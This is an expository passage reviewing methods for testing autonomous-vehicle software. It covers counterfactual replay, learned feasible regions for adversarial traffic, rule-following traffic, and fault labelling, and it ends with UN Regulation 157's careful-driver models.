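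In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues add a time limit. They use a *counterfactual replay*, rewinding the simulation to two seconds before the crash and running it again with the tested system's behaviour changed. They take the two-second figure from research on human reaction times. The other drivers can react differently in the replay.

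The tested system was a simple planner that follows a set path and controls only its speed. For each crash, a program first tried 100 combinations of three settings: the planner's preferred braking strength, and the widest and narrowest angles within which it checks for other cars. If none prevented the crash, a separately trained "safe" policy took over. This policy estimates how likely each of 30 randomly chosen actions is to end in a crash, and takes the least dangerous.

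The other cars were driven by models trained to reach their destinations without crashing, so most of the danger came from unusual driving rather than attempts to cause a crash. Nishiyama and colleagues compared 50 models with similar driving habits to 50 with varied habits, running 15,000 tests for each row of this table.

| Scene | Other drivers | Crashes | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the safe policy | Not avoided |
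|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 crashes, 377 (74%) were avoidable. The simulated cars had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds was just long enough to stop from full speed. At motorway speed, braking for two seconds would prevent far fewer crashes. Some of the crashes that neither method avoided happened because another car left its course and drove straight at the tested system, which is the kind of crash testers want to discard.

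One avoidable crash exposed a clear defect in the tested system. The car ahead stopped suddenly partway round a corner. The system braked, then accelerated again and hit the car, because the planner monitored only a narrow angle and the car had fallen outside it. A wider angle should have prevented this crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues caution that it could affect the planner's behaviour in other situations.

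### Counting the ways out

A replay tests one driver at a time. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, 2021) instead considers all the paths open to the car, using a grid with half-metre spacing. The program starts from the car's position and speed at a given moment and finds every place the car could reach in the next half-second within its steering and acceleration limits. It deletes places that are off the road or occupied by another car, then repeats the process from those that remain until just after the time of the crash. If no path is left, it starts again half a second earlier. The first start that leaves a path gives the last moment at which the car could have avoided the crash.

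The number of surviving paths shows how difficult the escape was. The program also records how much steering and acceleration the easiest path needs, and how precisely the car would have to follow it. A developer can use these figures to rank crashes.

To produce crashes, Ghodsi and colleagues let one or two nearby cars (challengers) drive at the tested system for three to five seconds. This caused 208 crashes in 630 runs. Challengers with strong acceleration and steering caused a crash in 107 of 210 runs, while those with the same steering but an eighth of the acceleration caused one in 26 of 210. An ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of the crashes by acting about two seconds before impact. The tested system was the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a car's speed from the traffic ahead. It does not control steering, which may help explain why it failed to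 avoid so many of these crashes.

"Ideal" here includes knowing the future, because the program fixes the other cars' paths in advance. A challenger that chases the tested system would follow it into the next lane, so some of the "safe" paths might not be safe. An ordinary driver would brake to let it in, which would make other paths safe. Ghodsi and colleagues built a version in which the other cars could react, but it was too slow and used too much memory. They also point out that a real vehicle needs time to detect danger and act on it. If that took one second of the two-second window, the car would have only one second left for the manoeuvre.

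### Learning the feasible region

All these methods judge a crash after a search has produced it, or search for an escape alongside it. FREA, by Chen and colleagues, instead restrains the challenger while it drives, letting it attack only as long as the tested system can still avoid a crash.

The set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids a crash is the *feasible region*. To define it, Chen and colleagues start with a constraint function h(s), which equals −1 if every other vehicle is more than 10 centimetres away and 18 if one is closer. They then define the optimal feasible value function:

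V*(s) = the minimum, over all driving policies, of the maximum of h from now on

The maximum gives the worst moment under each driving policy, and the minimum then selects the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V*(s) is zero or less, at least one policy never brings the car within 10 centimetres of another vehicle, so the state is in the feasible region. If V*(s) is above zero, every policy brings the car that close, and the crash is unavoidable.

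Nobody can try every policy, so a neural network has to estimate V*. Watching only the tested system would show only what that system can escape, so Chen and colleagues collected 300,000 driving records in advance. Of these, 100,000 came from each of two driving programs in ordinary traffic, and another 100,000 came from one of the programs while an unrestrained challenger attacked it.

A second network, Q, estimates the worst that will follow if the car takes a particular action first. Training moves it towards

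0.02 × h(s) + 0.98 × max{h(s), V(s′)}

where s′ is the next state. The maximum carries a future crash back to the earlier states that lead to it. Training then fits V to the values of Q, and penalises V nine times as heavily for being above Q as for being below it. V therefore settles near the value of the best action in the records. An escape that no driver in the records attempted may not count.

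In the exact definition, the 18 could be any positive number because only the sign of V* matters, but its size makes a difference in a learned network. If the network cannot tell a group of similar states apart, it may predict their average. With a value of 18, that average turns positive once about one case in 19 ends in contact. With 12, which Chen and colleagues also tried (with a 50-centimetre distance), the threshold is one in 13. They looked for settings that kept the average value near zero, then chose the pair that looked better when plotted. They acknowledge that the region changes with these settings and attribute this to the limited data.

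Once the region is fixed, the challenger trains with a switch. If the tested system is inside the region both now and at the next step, the challenger learns from its attack reward. It earns this by approaching a point on the tested system's planned route, with a bonus of 15 for getting within two metres of that point. It gets nothing for hitting the tested system, and loses 15 if it hits background traffic. If either state is outside the region, the attack reward no longer counts, and training favours actions that bring V back down. (The printed formula would favour actions that push V up, but this is probably a sign error, since the text describes the opposite.)

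Chen and colleagues compared this challenger with two others in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One had the same attack reward but no feasible region. The other lost up to 1 point per step while the tested system was outside the region, which is a weak deterrent compared with a bonus of 15. The tested system was the same "expert" driving program throughout. The table gives results for junctions in two simulated towns, Town05 first.

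| Challenger | Runs with a crash | Share of states before a crash that were outside the region | Distance between the cars on first leaving the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 37.5% / 30.0% | 35.56% / 51.18% | 10.57 m / 12.40 m |
| Penalty-based | 11.25% / 24.29% | 34.92% / 45.36% | 9.13 m / 9.16 m |
| FREA | 5.0% / 5.71% | 31.10% / 27.18% | 6.25 m / 4.94 m |

FREA still produced more near misses than ordinary traffic, and about as many as the penalty-based challenger. Its crashes were the least severe. The fall in crashes is good evidence that the restraint worked, because the expert did escape in every run without a crash.

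The last two columns are weaker evidence because the learned region that restrained FREA was also used to measure them. They may also be based on very few crashes. The percentages are consistent with 80 runs in one town and 70 in the other, which would mean about four crashes in each for FREA.

A useful test must also find faults in weaker systems. In both towns, PlanT, a learned planner, crashed in 1% of runs in ordinary traffic and in 10% against a FREA challenger trained on the expert. Against that challenger, the expert crashed in 4% of runs in the first town and 9% in the second, so the two systems differ clearly only in the first town. Against the unguided challenger, PlanT crashed in 61% of runs in the first town and 70% in the second. Nobody replayed PlanT's crashes against FREA with another driver to check how many were avoidable.

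FREA appears to check each challenger separately against the tested system, even when several attack at once. Separate checks would miss cases where the system could escape either of two challengers alone but not both together.

### What SaFeR and ScenePilot changed

FREA's challenger sometimes drives in ways that no person would. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the feasible region but takes the challenger's moves from a model trained on recorded human driving. Twice a second, the model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by how likely a driver is to choose them, and the challenger may use only the top 20. It picks the one that brings it closest to the tested system without taking that system out of the region. It picks a move that would take the system out of the region only if all 20 would.

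Cui and colleagues tested this on 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They counted how often the challenger hit a car that repeated its recorded path without reacting, then how often a learned planner controlling that car got through safely. Using the feasible region raised the planner's success rate from 52.7% to 86.5%, while the challenger's hit rate against the unreacting car fell only from 82.7% to 76.1%. In the same test, FREA had a planner success rate of 71.9% and a hit rate of 53.6%.

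The limit of 20 moves also affects the results. The challenger hit the unreacting car in 20.3% of scenes when limited to the top 10 moves and in 79.4% when limited to the top 50, but with 50 its speeds matched recorded driving much less closely.

As with Calò and colleagues' search, solving a scene proves that an escape existed, but failing to solve it doesn't prove that none did. The planner solved 32.4% of a rival generator's scenes, but Cui and colleagues still take this as a sign that most of that generator's collisions were unavoidable. They measured this with only one planner, which had also supplied some of the driving that the network learned the region from. A different planner might find other escapes, or miss some that this one found.

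*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate crashes that are avoidable in principle but that the tested system fails to avoid. It therefore uses two scores. The first is learned during the test and estimates how close the tested system is to crashing. The second uses physics instead of the learned region. It starts from the RSS safe distances but assumes that there is no response time and that both cars brake as hard as they can, then allows for a swerve if there is time for one. A switch much like FREA's restores feasibility when the physical score falls too low and otherwise raises the risk. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold during training so that the challenger does not always push to the same limit.

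They criticise FREA's region for depending on the driving system under test. This is partly true of the learned version, because two driving programs supplied the data, but not of the region's definition, which takes the best of all policies.

A physical formula is easier to inspect than a network, but it can also be wrong. For two cars in one lane, Ruan and colleagues take the larger of two distances:

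- the difference between the cars' stopping distances
- (v_r − v_f)² / (2 × (b_r − b_f)), where v is speed, b is strongest braking, and r and f are the rear and front cars

The second distance corrects RSS for cases where the rear car brakes harder than the vehicle ahead, but it applies only if the two speeds match while both vehicles are still moving. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² follows one at 22 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s². The front car stops first, so a gap of about 22 metres is enough, but the printed rule requires 32 metres. Requiring too large a gap excludes some fair tests but does not let in unfair ones.

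On eight kinds of encounter in CARLA, ScenePilot caused a crash in 89.3% of runs, averaged over three learned controllers, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method. These controllers were very limited, each receiving only four numbers: the distance to its next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate and whether a vehicle was in front. They could not detect a car approaching from the side, so they might fail to avoid a crash that was physically avoidable. In a separate test with 100 left-turn cases, three more capable driving systems crashed in only 11% to 16%, while the three limited controllers crashed in 57% to 88%.

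Retraining provides better evidence that many of the crashes were avoidable. Ruan and colleagues trained one of the limited controllers further on ScenePilot's encounters and tested it on routes it had not practised. Its crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, whereas training on encounters from the best earlier method reduced it to 13.4%. The same controller, with the same four numbers, could therefore avoid most of these crashes.

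### From avoidable to responsible

Nishiyama and colleagues write that developers "can (and should)" fix avoidable failures, and present avoidability as more flexible and relevant than a fixed RSS rule. But the fact that developers can fix a failure does not by itself show that they should.

In one of Ghodsi and colleagues' examples, two challengers accelerate into the tested system from behind. The system can escape only by changing lanes at the start, before most drivers would have noticed anything. The crash is avoidable, but a court would first consider whether the drivers behind were at fault. A test based only on avoidability would also count the rear-end crash at the red light as the waiting car's failure if the junction was empty.

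Full information makes this problem worse, because the swerve a program chooses can look pointless, or even reckless, when it has to begin. Letting the program act earlier has a similar effect, since a car can avoid any crash by not setting out. The two-second limit is reasonable, but it is a judgment call, much like deciding when blame begins in a formal rule.

Judging fault by avoidability can also be too lenient. If the tested system follows a lorry so closely that it can't stop, it may have no way to avoid a crash in the last two seconds, and judging fault from a replay of those seconds would clear it of a danger it created. FREA could hide this kind of defect because its switch responds when the tested system leaves the feasible region, whoever caused it, so a system that tailgates may face a gentler challenger.

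If the learned region is too large, the challenger will produce crashes that nobody could have avoided, and testers will blame the tested system for them. If it is too small, the challenger will hold back in encounters that might have exposed a defect. A successful replay is much stronger evidence than the sign of V that an individual crash was avoidable. It also gives the developer an example of what the system should have done, although it does not show that the system had enough information to choose that action.

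Another difficulty is that the challenger itself may break traffic rules. Chen and colleagues show FREA's challenger crossing a solid yellow line to attack and, in another run, reversing at the tested system after a first attempt failed. The challenger receives no map, so it has no information about where the lines are. Limiting it to likely human moves does not solve this, because people break rules too. SaFeR's challenger does not give way at junctions, which Cui and colleagues present as an imitation of real accidents. The tested system may have been able to avoid a crash in all these encounters, but the challenger would be at fault under most traffic codes.

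The best reply is that a test may rightly demand more than the law does. An automated car can watch every direction at once and never gets tired, so there is little reason to allow it every excuse an ordinary driver has. The draft British safety principles already call for vehicles to respond to hazards that other people create. Ghodsi and colleagues also defend deliberately pessimistic encounters as a benchmark, arguing that they can show which of two systems copes better even if neither is expected to avoid a crash in all of them.

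This is a good reason to keep avoidable crashes in a test, including those in which the challenger broke the law, but not to report them as caused by the tested system. Any requirement beyond the law also needs a limit, because evasive habits cause problems in ordinary traffic, as with the car that jumps forward at a red light. Avoidability alone doesn't account for those problems, since it is judged only from the encounter that ended in a crash. To set the limit, a tester has to decide how much a driver could reasonably have foreseen, and many researchers use a model of a competent human for this.

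## Making other traffic lawful, and labelling fault after the crash

Modelling a competent human is difficult, and many software testers do without it. Some make the other cars drive by the rules, so that those cars are rarely at fault. Others let the traffic break the rules, then label fault after each crash.

### Copies of the tested system in every car

Huai and colleagues call their tool DoppelTest because it uses doppelgängers, or copies, of the tested system instead of a challenger. Every simulated car runs its own copy of Apollo 7.0, and a coordinating program tells each copy where the others are. No car is programmed to cause a crash. The genetic algorithm searches for difficult traffic by favouring scenarios in which road users come close together, their routes cross, the cars make many different decisions and violations occur.

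Huai and colleagues argue that if two cars running the same software collide, at least one must have made a mistake, so the software has a bug. A developer doesn't need to know which car was at fault, because both have the bug.

The RSS proofs give this argument some support. Cars that start safely and have each other's exact positions can collide only if at least one fails to make the proper response.

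In 240 hours of testing on a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. Huai and colleagues checked them by hand, discarded 42, and sorted the other 123 into eight kinds of bug.

| What Apollo did | Violations |
|---|---|
| Reacted too late when another road user suddenly changed direction | 41 |
| Rolled past a stop sign at about 0.2 m/s without fully stopping | 33 |
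| Failed to plan around something moving slowly into its path | 19 |
| Predicted another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Used the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle, then hit a car when moving back | 9 |
| Stopped on the line at a junction, then drove on through a red light | 5 |
| Tried to go ahead of a car that had priority at a junction | 2 |
| Failed to find a route that existed | 2 |

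Only 83 of these are collisions. The other 40 can be blamed on the car without the argument about copies, since a car that rolls past a stop sign breaks the rule regardless of other traffic. Apollo's developers accepted a fix for one of the eight bugs, which is independent evidence that at least that one was real.

In all 42 discarded cases, a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had right of way. Pedestrians were the only road users that Apollo did not control, and they followed fixed routes without reacting to traffic. Using copies of Apollo to drive the other cars therefore removes fault by those cars, but not by pedestrians. Some of the 42 cases arguably should have been kept, because a slow car that has a pedestrian's exact position could often stop, and under the draft British safety principles it would be expected to try.

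### What copies cannot reveal

Testing the software against copies of itself leaves out any behaviour the software never produces. If it never moves into a gap of less than 20 metres, for example, no copy will test how it responds to a driver who does.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give some idea of how large this effect can be. They trained driving policies by *self-play*, in which one neural network controls every car in the scene. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no crashes among copies of itself, but about ten times as many when the other cars followed the intelligent driver model. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. A good record among copies is therefore weak evidence of safety among other drivers, though the difference could be much smaller for Apollo, which did not learn to drive among copies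 of itself.

Copies can also get into crashes that a human might have prevented. In one of DoppelTest's most complicated crashes, an Apollo car is stopped in the road. A second pulls out to pass it, meets a third coming the other way and stops across the centre line to let it through. The third treats the second as a stationary obstacle, tries to drive around it and also stops on the line. The second then moves back into its own lane and hits the first, which is now travelling at 10 m/s. The second car should have checked for the first in any case, so this is a real defect. But a human in the third car might have waited or waved the second on, so the test does not show how often the defect would cause a crash in ordinary traffic.

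Because DoppelTest bypasses perception, it also misses crashes that begin with a perception error. *DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested all of Apollo 8.0, including its cameras and laser sensors. In one crash, Apollo mistook two crashed cars for a single large obstacle in the next lane and failed to detect the car blocking its own lane.

Bypassing perception does make some diagnoses more reliable. Both teams saw Apollo stop at a red light with its front past the line, then drive on while the light was still red. Lu and colleagues attributed this to perception losing track of the signal. Huai and colleagues, who had bypassed perception, traced it to the planner, which considers only signals ahead of the car's front end. (A police officer confirmed to them that the manoeuvre would justify a ticket.) The teams tested different versions of Apollo, so these may be separate bugs, but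 the behaviour can occur without a perception error.

### Rules for the other cars

Lu and colleagues' tool, DynNPC, keeps one tested system and makes the other cars follow rules while the simulation runs. ("NPC" stands for non-player character, a term from video games.) Before another car begins a manoeuvre, the program checks these conditions:

- To slow down in front of the tested system, it must be at least 30 metres ahead and show its brake lights. It may brake at no more than 8 m/s².
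- To speed up behind the tested system, it must be at least 30 metres back, and it may not exceed the tested system's speed or the speed limit.
- To change lanes in front of the tested system, it must be at least 30 metres ahead, signal and not cross a solid line.
- To turn at a junction, it must signal and use a lane meant for turning. It must obey red lights but may turn right on red if there is no separate signal for right turns.
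- It may park only where parking is allowed, and it may never reverse.

The program then predicts the tested system's path, assuming it keeps its current speed. If one of the permitted manoeuvres crosses that path, the other car takes it, and otherwise it takes one at random. The other car's speed is set with a *station-time graph*, which plots distance along its path against time. The tested system appears on this graph as a block covering the stretch of that path it will occupy and the period when it will be there. The other car yields if its line on the graph passes below the block, overtakes if the line passes above it, and drives adversarially if the line is aimed through it. A genetic algorithm chooses each car's strategy, starting position and speed, as well as the weather and traffic lights.

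The 30-metre gap is reasonable at city speeds but not at higher ones. With the RSS parameters from the earlier worked example, two cars both travelling at 50 km/h need 25 metres between them, but at 72 km/h they need 43 metres. If the tested system is travelling at 50 km/h and the car that moves in front of it is travelling at 18 km/h, they need 35 metres.

The rules also don't require a car turning left to yield to oncoming traffic. It needs only the right lane, a signal and a green light. Lu and colleagues illustrate the choice of manoeuvre with an oncoming car that could go straight or turn left, and turns left because that crosses the tested system's path. In one of the defects they report, Apollo was going straight through a junction, ignored a car turning slowly across its path and collided with it. They count this collision as caused by Apollo. Ignoring a slow car is a defect, but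 under both the Chinese and the Californian rules, the turning driver is the first to be considered at fault.

The distance rules also don't apply between the other cars, which sometimes crash into each other. In one case, Apollo hit two cars ahead of it after they collided and stopped abruptly. Lu and colleagues again attribute the crash to Apollo, because its perception estimated the gap incorrectly. But a car that stops by hitting another can decelerate much faster than the limit b_max in RSS, so Apollo might not have been responsible under that standard.

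A third weakness is that the other cars check the rules only when they choose a manoeuvre, and then carry it out to the end. On a straight road, each car changed manoeuvre about three times in a run of up to 30 seconds, so several seconds could pass between checks. If the tested system brakes during that time, a car that started its manoeuvre lawfully may end up breaking the rules. This may explain why Apollo caused only 24.10% of the violations on the straight road and 16.51% at the crossroad when Lu and colleagues made all the other cars use the overtaking strategy. In most of the remaining violations, a fast car ran into the stopped Apollo car from behind or from the side.

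### An audit of other tools

To show why their rules were needed, Lu and colleagues cite Huai and colleagues' earlier paper on DoppelTest, in which a generator produced 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all caused by other vehicles. The figure is accurate, but the generator was a simple baseline that Huai and colleagues built for comparison, not a published testing tool. It put one Apollo car among obstacles that moved at constant speed and ignored traffic rules and each other. In 1,097 of the 1,109 collisions, an obstacle hit the Apollo car from behind while the car was waiting at a stop line or driving normally. In the other 12, an obstacle broke a traffic rule that Apollo expected it to obey.

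Huai and colleagues did not run published tools because the simulator those tools need is no longer maintained, but they consider the baseline similar in capability. The baseline's results show that careless traffic can produce a thousand useless crashes, but not that published tools do equally badly.

Lu and colleagues tested that directly by running DynNPC and four published tools on Apollo 8.0 for 12 hours on each type of road, with five repetitions. The table gives the average number of violations per run and the percentage they attribute to Apollo.

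| Tool | How it controls other cars | Straight road | Crossroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | Changes manoeuvres and speeds every five seconds | 245.8 (14.89%) | not run |
| AutoFuzz | Uses a neural network to predict which changes will cause violations | 160.6 (17.19%) | 112.4 (13.52%) |
| CRISCO | Combines patterns taken from real traffic | 138.4 (48.70%) | 104.0 (32.12%) |
| BehAVExplor | Looks for varied behaviour by the tested system | 101.8 (74.46%) | 84.8 (55.90%) |
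| DynNPC | Applies its rules during the run | 190.2 (80.65%) | 85.0 (82.12%) |

On the straight road, AV-Fuzzer produced the most violations, but only about 37 were attributed to Apollo, compared with 76 for BehAVExplor and 153 for DynNPC. A developer who ranked the tools by total violations would choose the one with the lowest percentage of useful results.

DynNPC's high percentages come from its rules, not its genetic algorithm. When Lu and colleagues kept the rules but chose the starting conditions at random, Apollo still caused 79.20% of the violations on the straight road and 80.11% at the crossroad. The genetic algorithm mainly increased the number found, from 89 to 153 on the straight road.

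The choice of 30 metres made a large difference. Averaged over the two types of road, the results were:

| Minimum gap | All violations | Attributed to Apollo | Percentage | Distinct patterns of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 404.8 | 141.9 | 35.05% | 7.0 |
| 30 m | 137.6 | 116.6 | 81.39% | 9.5 |
| 40 m | 82.8 | 78.6 | 94.93% | 5.5 |

(At 30 metres, Lu and colleagues averaged the percentages for the two roads. The counts in the same row give 85%.)

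Testing with the shortest gap therefore found the most violations attributed to Apollo, but a developer would have had to pick them out from about 263 others. Testing with the longest gap gave almost no false alarms but missed many failures. A high percentage is not enough to recommend a tool, since a tester can raise it by making the traffic gentler.

These are also percentages of all violations, not just crashes. The violations include crossing a forbidden line, running a red light and failing to reach the destination in time. If Apollo arrives late because it stayed behind a slow car it could have overtaken, that counts as a violation caused by Apollo. Of the 20 failure patterns DynNPC found, 12 were collisions and four involved getting stuck. Lu and colleagues give no separate percentage for collisions, so 80.65% is not an estimate of how often Apollo was at fault in a crash.

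### Fault from positions at the moment of impact

The simplest way to label a crash afterwards is to look at where the two vehicles were and how they were moving when they touched. Distelzweig and colleagues do this with rules based on those of nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for driving software. A vehicle counts as stationary below 0.1 m/s. Another vehicle counts as ahead if it is within a 60° cone in front of the tested system, and as behind if it is within a 30° sector at the back. The tested system counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and is drifting sideways.

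The last column of the table gives a crash that each rule would mislabel by ordinary standards of traffic law.

| Situation at impact | Is the tested system at fault? | A crash that the rule mislabels |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system is stationary | No | It cuts in front of a lorry and stops |
| The other vehicle is stationary | Yes | The other vehicle cuts in and stops |
| The other vehicle is ahead and the gap is closing | Yes | The other vehicle is driving on the wrong side of the road |
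| The other vehicle is behind | Only if the tested system is changing lanes | The tested system brakes hard for no reason and is still rolling at impact |
| The contact is from the side | Only if the tested system is changing lanes | The tested system turns left across an oncoming car, which hits its side |
| The other party is a pedestrian or cyclist | Yes | A pedestrian walks into the side of a slow-moving car |

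A single crash can show the first two errors. Suppose a car doing 5 m/s moves into the lane of a lorry doing 15 m/s, 15 metres ahead of it, and brakes to a stop in one second. The lorry driver takes half a second to respond, then brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the stationary car at about 12 m/s. The lorry needed about 36 metres to stop and had less than 18, so the driver who cut in is responsible. But because the car was stationary when it was hit, the tested system is not at fault under the rules if it is the car, and is at fault if it is the lorry. Both results are wrong because the rules don't take into account how the car came to be there.

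The nuPlan rule would also reverse the label on Huai and colleagues' 42 pedestrian crashes. They discarded all of them because the pedestrian had walked into the car, whereas the rule would count every one against Apollo. In Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark, pedestrians and cyclists repeat recorded movements without reacting. A cyclist could therefore ride into the back of the test car if it was driving more slowly than the recorded car, and the rule would still count the crash against the tested system.

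At junctions, the fault label can depend on which vehicle arrives slightly earlier. A tested system that fails to yield is labelled at fault if it hits a crossing car in front of it, but not if it arrives a moment sooner and the crossing car hits its side. Distelzweig and colleagues have not yet added traffic lights or stop signs, so their program could not use right of way to correct this.

These rules are transparent and need no judgement, so a program can apply them to thousands of crashes in the same way. In this benchmark, a run scores zero if the tested system causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Any collision ends the run, so a car that crashes before reaching its goal scores zero whoever was at fault. The fault label does affect the separate rate of at-fault collisions, and therefore the tenfold difference in that rate between copies and other traffic.

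### Tools that diagnose the cause

To assign fault when a car cuts in and then stops, a program needs to consider what happened before the impact. In *DiaVio*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) used a language model for this. They wrote a formal language for describing crashes, so that a simulated crash and a written report of a real one could take the same form, and then trained the model further on real accident reports. Given a simulated violation, DiaVio determines whether the tested system caused it and what kind of violation it was.

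Real reports contain much practical knowledge about fault, but a model trained on them may also learn shortcuts, such as blaming the rear driver. The model can only use the facts in the description. If the description of the lorry crash began after the car had finished changing lanes, the lorry would appear to be at fault. A simulated crash can also be unlike any in the reports, for example when a car is programmed to cross the tested system's path whenever it can.

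ACAV (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses recordings of accidents involving Apollo. It finds the moments when Apollo was in danger, then uses a station-time graph to work out which events led to the crash. Sun and colleagues report that it identified such events in 93.64% of 110 recordings. They also planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 accidents. ACAV identified the correct causal events in 96.44% of the accidents caused by prediction errors and 85.73% of those caused by planning errors.

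These are good results, but they do not measure how well ACAV decides which driver was at fault. The 93.64% is the share of recordings in which it found a cause, correct or not. In the larger test, the researchers had planted a fault in Apollo, so a tool that always blamed Apollo would have named the right party every time. To test whether ACAV can clear Apollo, they would have needed crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

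ACAV could easily mislabel the lorry crash if Apollo were driving the lorry. Apollo would probably not have predicted that the car would cut in and stop, and ACAV might report a prediction error because it looks for causes inside Apollo. The prediction would have been wrong, but a competent driver might have made the same one and had no better chance of stopping.

Other diagnostic tools have the same limitation. In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the faulty part of Apollo's code. They include a test case only if the current version of Apollo passes it and a version with a known fault fails it. This is strong evidence that the fault caused the failure, but it leaves no cases in which the other driver was to blame. In their comparison, ACAV did reasonably well on collisions but poorly on broken traffic rules and unfinished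 journeys.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of counterfactual replay. The method replaces one component of the driving system at a time with an idealised version and checks whether the violation disappears. On the paper's benchmark of real and planted bugs, it identified the faulty component in every case. Testers could also use it to look for blameless crashes. If a crash still happens when every component is ideal, that is some evidence that the tested system could not have avoided it.

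In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) change both the surrounding traffic and the software to find which road user triggered an accident and which setting made the software vulnerable. But the road user who triggers a crash is not always at fault, as the oncoming car in the left-turn crash shows.

### How far the audit depends on its labels

To produce their percentages, Lu and colleagues first used DiaVio to determine whether Apollo had caused each violation. ACAV then helped them find the faulty component in collisions, and people examined the rest. Two members of the team independently classified each violation attributed to Apollo by its type, the other cars' manoeuvres and the underlying cause. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.862 (a measure that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

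That agreement concerns the kind of failure, not who was at fault. According to Lu and colleagues, the two people examined violations that DiaVio had already attributed to Apollo. Their review could catch violations wrongly attributed to Apollo, but not those wrongly attributed to another car. Four of DiaVio's five authors also worked on DynNPC, so largely the same team designed both the traffic rules and the tool that judged the results. Lu and colleagues do not report DiaVio's error rate on these violations.

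Random errors would not explain DynNPC's lead, because they make the tools look more alike than they are. If DiaVio mislabelled 10% of cases, regardless of who was really at fault, and nobody corrected the errors, the true figure behind AV-Fuzzer's 14.89% would be about 6%, and the one behind DynNPC's 80.65% would be about 88%.

Errors that affect some kinds of crash more than others are a bigger problem. If DiaVio tended to assign fault to any driver who had just changed lanes, for example, it would lower the percentages of tools that produce many lane changes. But even if a third of the AV-Fuzzer violations attributed to other cars were really Apollo's, AV-Fuzzer's percentage would rise only to 43%, still far below DynNPC's. BehAVExplor's percentage is much closer. On the straight road, relabelling six or seven of its 102 violations would bring it level with DynNPC. The evidence that DynNPC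 has a better percentage than BehAVExplor therefore comes mainly from the crossroad, where the gap is 26 points, and those results may include cars that turned left without yielding.

Another team's results for AV-Fuzzer show how much fault labels could matter. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on a straight road with Apollo 7.0 and two other cars. They describe their method as recording collisions caused by the tested system, and report an average of 302 for AV-Fuzzer in 1,600 simulations, or 19%. In Lu and colleagues' audit, AV-Fuzzer produced 36.6 violations attributed to Apollo in 665.8 simulations, or 5.5%, even though they also counted violations other than collisions. The tests used different versions of Apollo and numbers of cars, which may explain part of the gap. But *From Conflicts to Collisions* gives little more than a rule of thumb for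 assigning fault, that a collision is probably the other car's fault if the tested system is in front. Under that rule, Apollo would be at fault for hitting a car that had just cut in, while Lu and colleagues excuse Apollo if the cut-in left it too little time to avoid the collision.

A better check would have people label a random sample of violations from every tool, including those DiaVio attributed to other cars, without knowing which tool produced them. They would need to record separately whether Apollo had a defect and whether another driver broke a rule, because both are true in a crash like the one with the slow left-turning car.

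## The careful and competent human driver as a standard

An authority approving a vehicle can use a reference driver to judge whether a crash should have been avoided, without considering who broke a rule. For many crashes, the judgment depends on a few numbers in the driver model, such as reaction time and braking strength.

### Preventable and unpreventable crashes

The most developed rule of this kind is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, which came into force in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. UN treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

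An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex explains what "preventable" means in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes suddenly, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. A collision is preventable if a simulated competent and careful human driver avoids it. Another road user creates the danger in all three situations, and it makes no difference whether that road user broke the law.

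The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. This requirement is almost the same as rule five of RSS and does not mention human ability. The annex adds that a system may well prevent some crashes that are "unpreventable" by human standards. The human driver is therefore a minimum standard, and a system is not automatically excused because the model driver would also have crashed.

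For cut-ins, the regulation has a binding formula. The system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in m/s. The time to collision is taken when the outside of the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by v gives the gap, v²/12 + 0.35v, which is the distance a car needs if it waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The formula applies only if the other car keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A system that notices the movement as soon as it becomes visible therefore has at least 1.07 seconds before it must be braking, which is roughly a human reaction time.

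### Two model drivers

To decide whether other crashes were preventable, an authority can take guidance from two model drivers in the annex. Both can only brake.

One is the Japanese model, which the country's car manufacturers have documented. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
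2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

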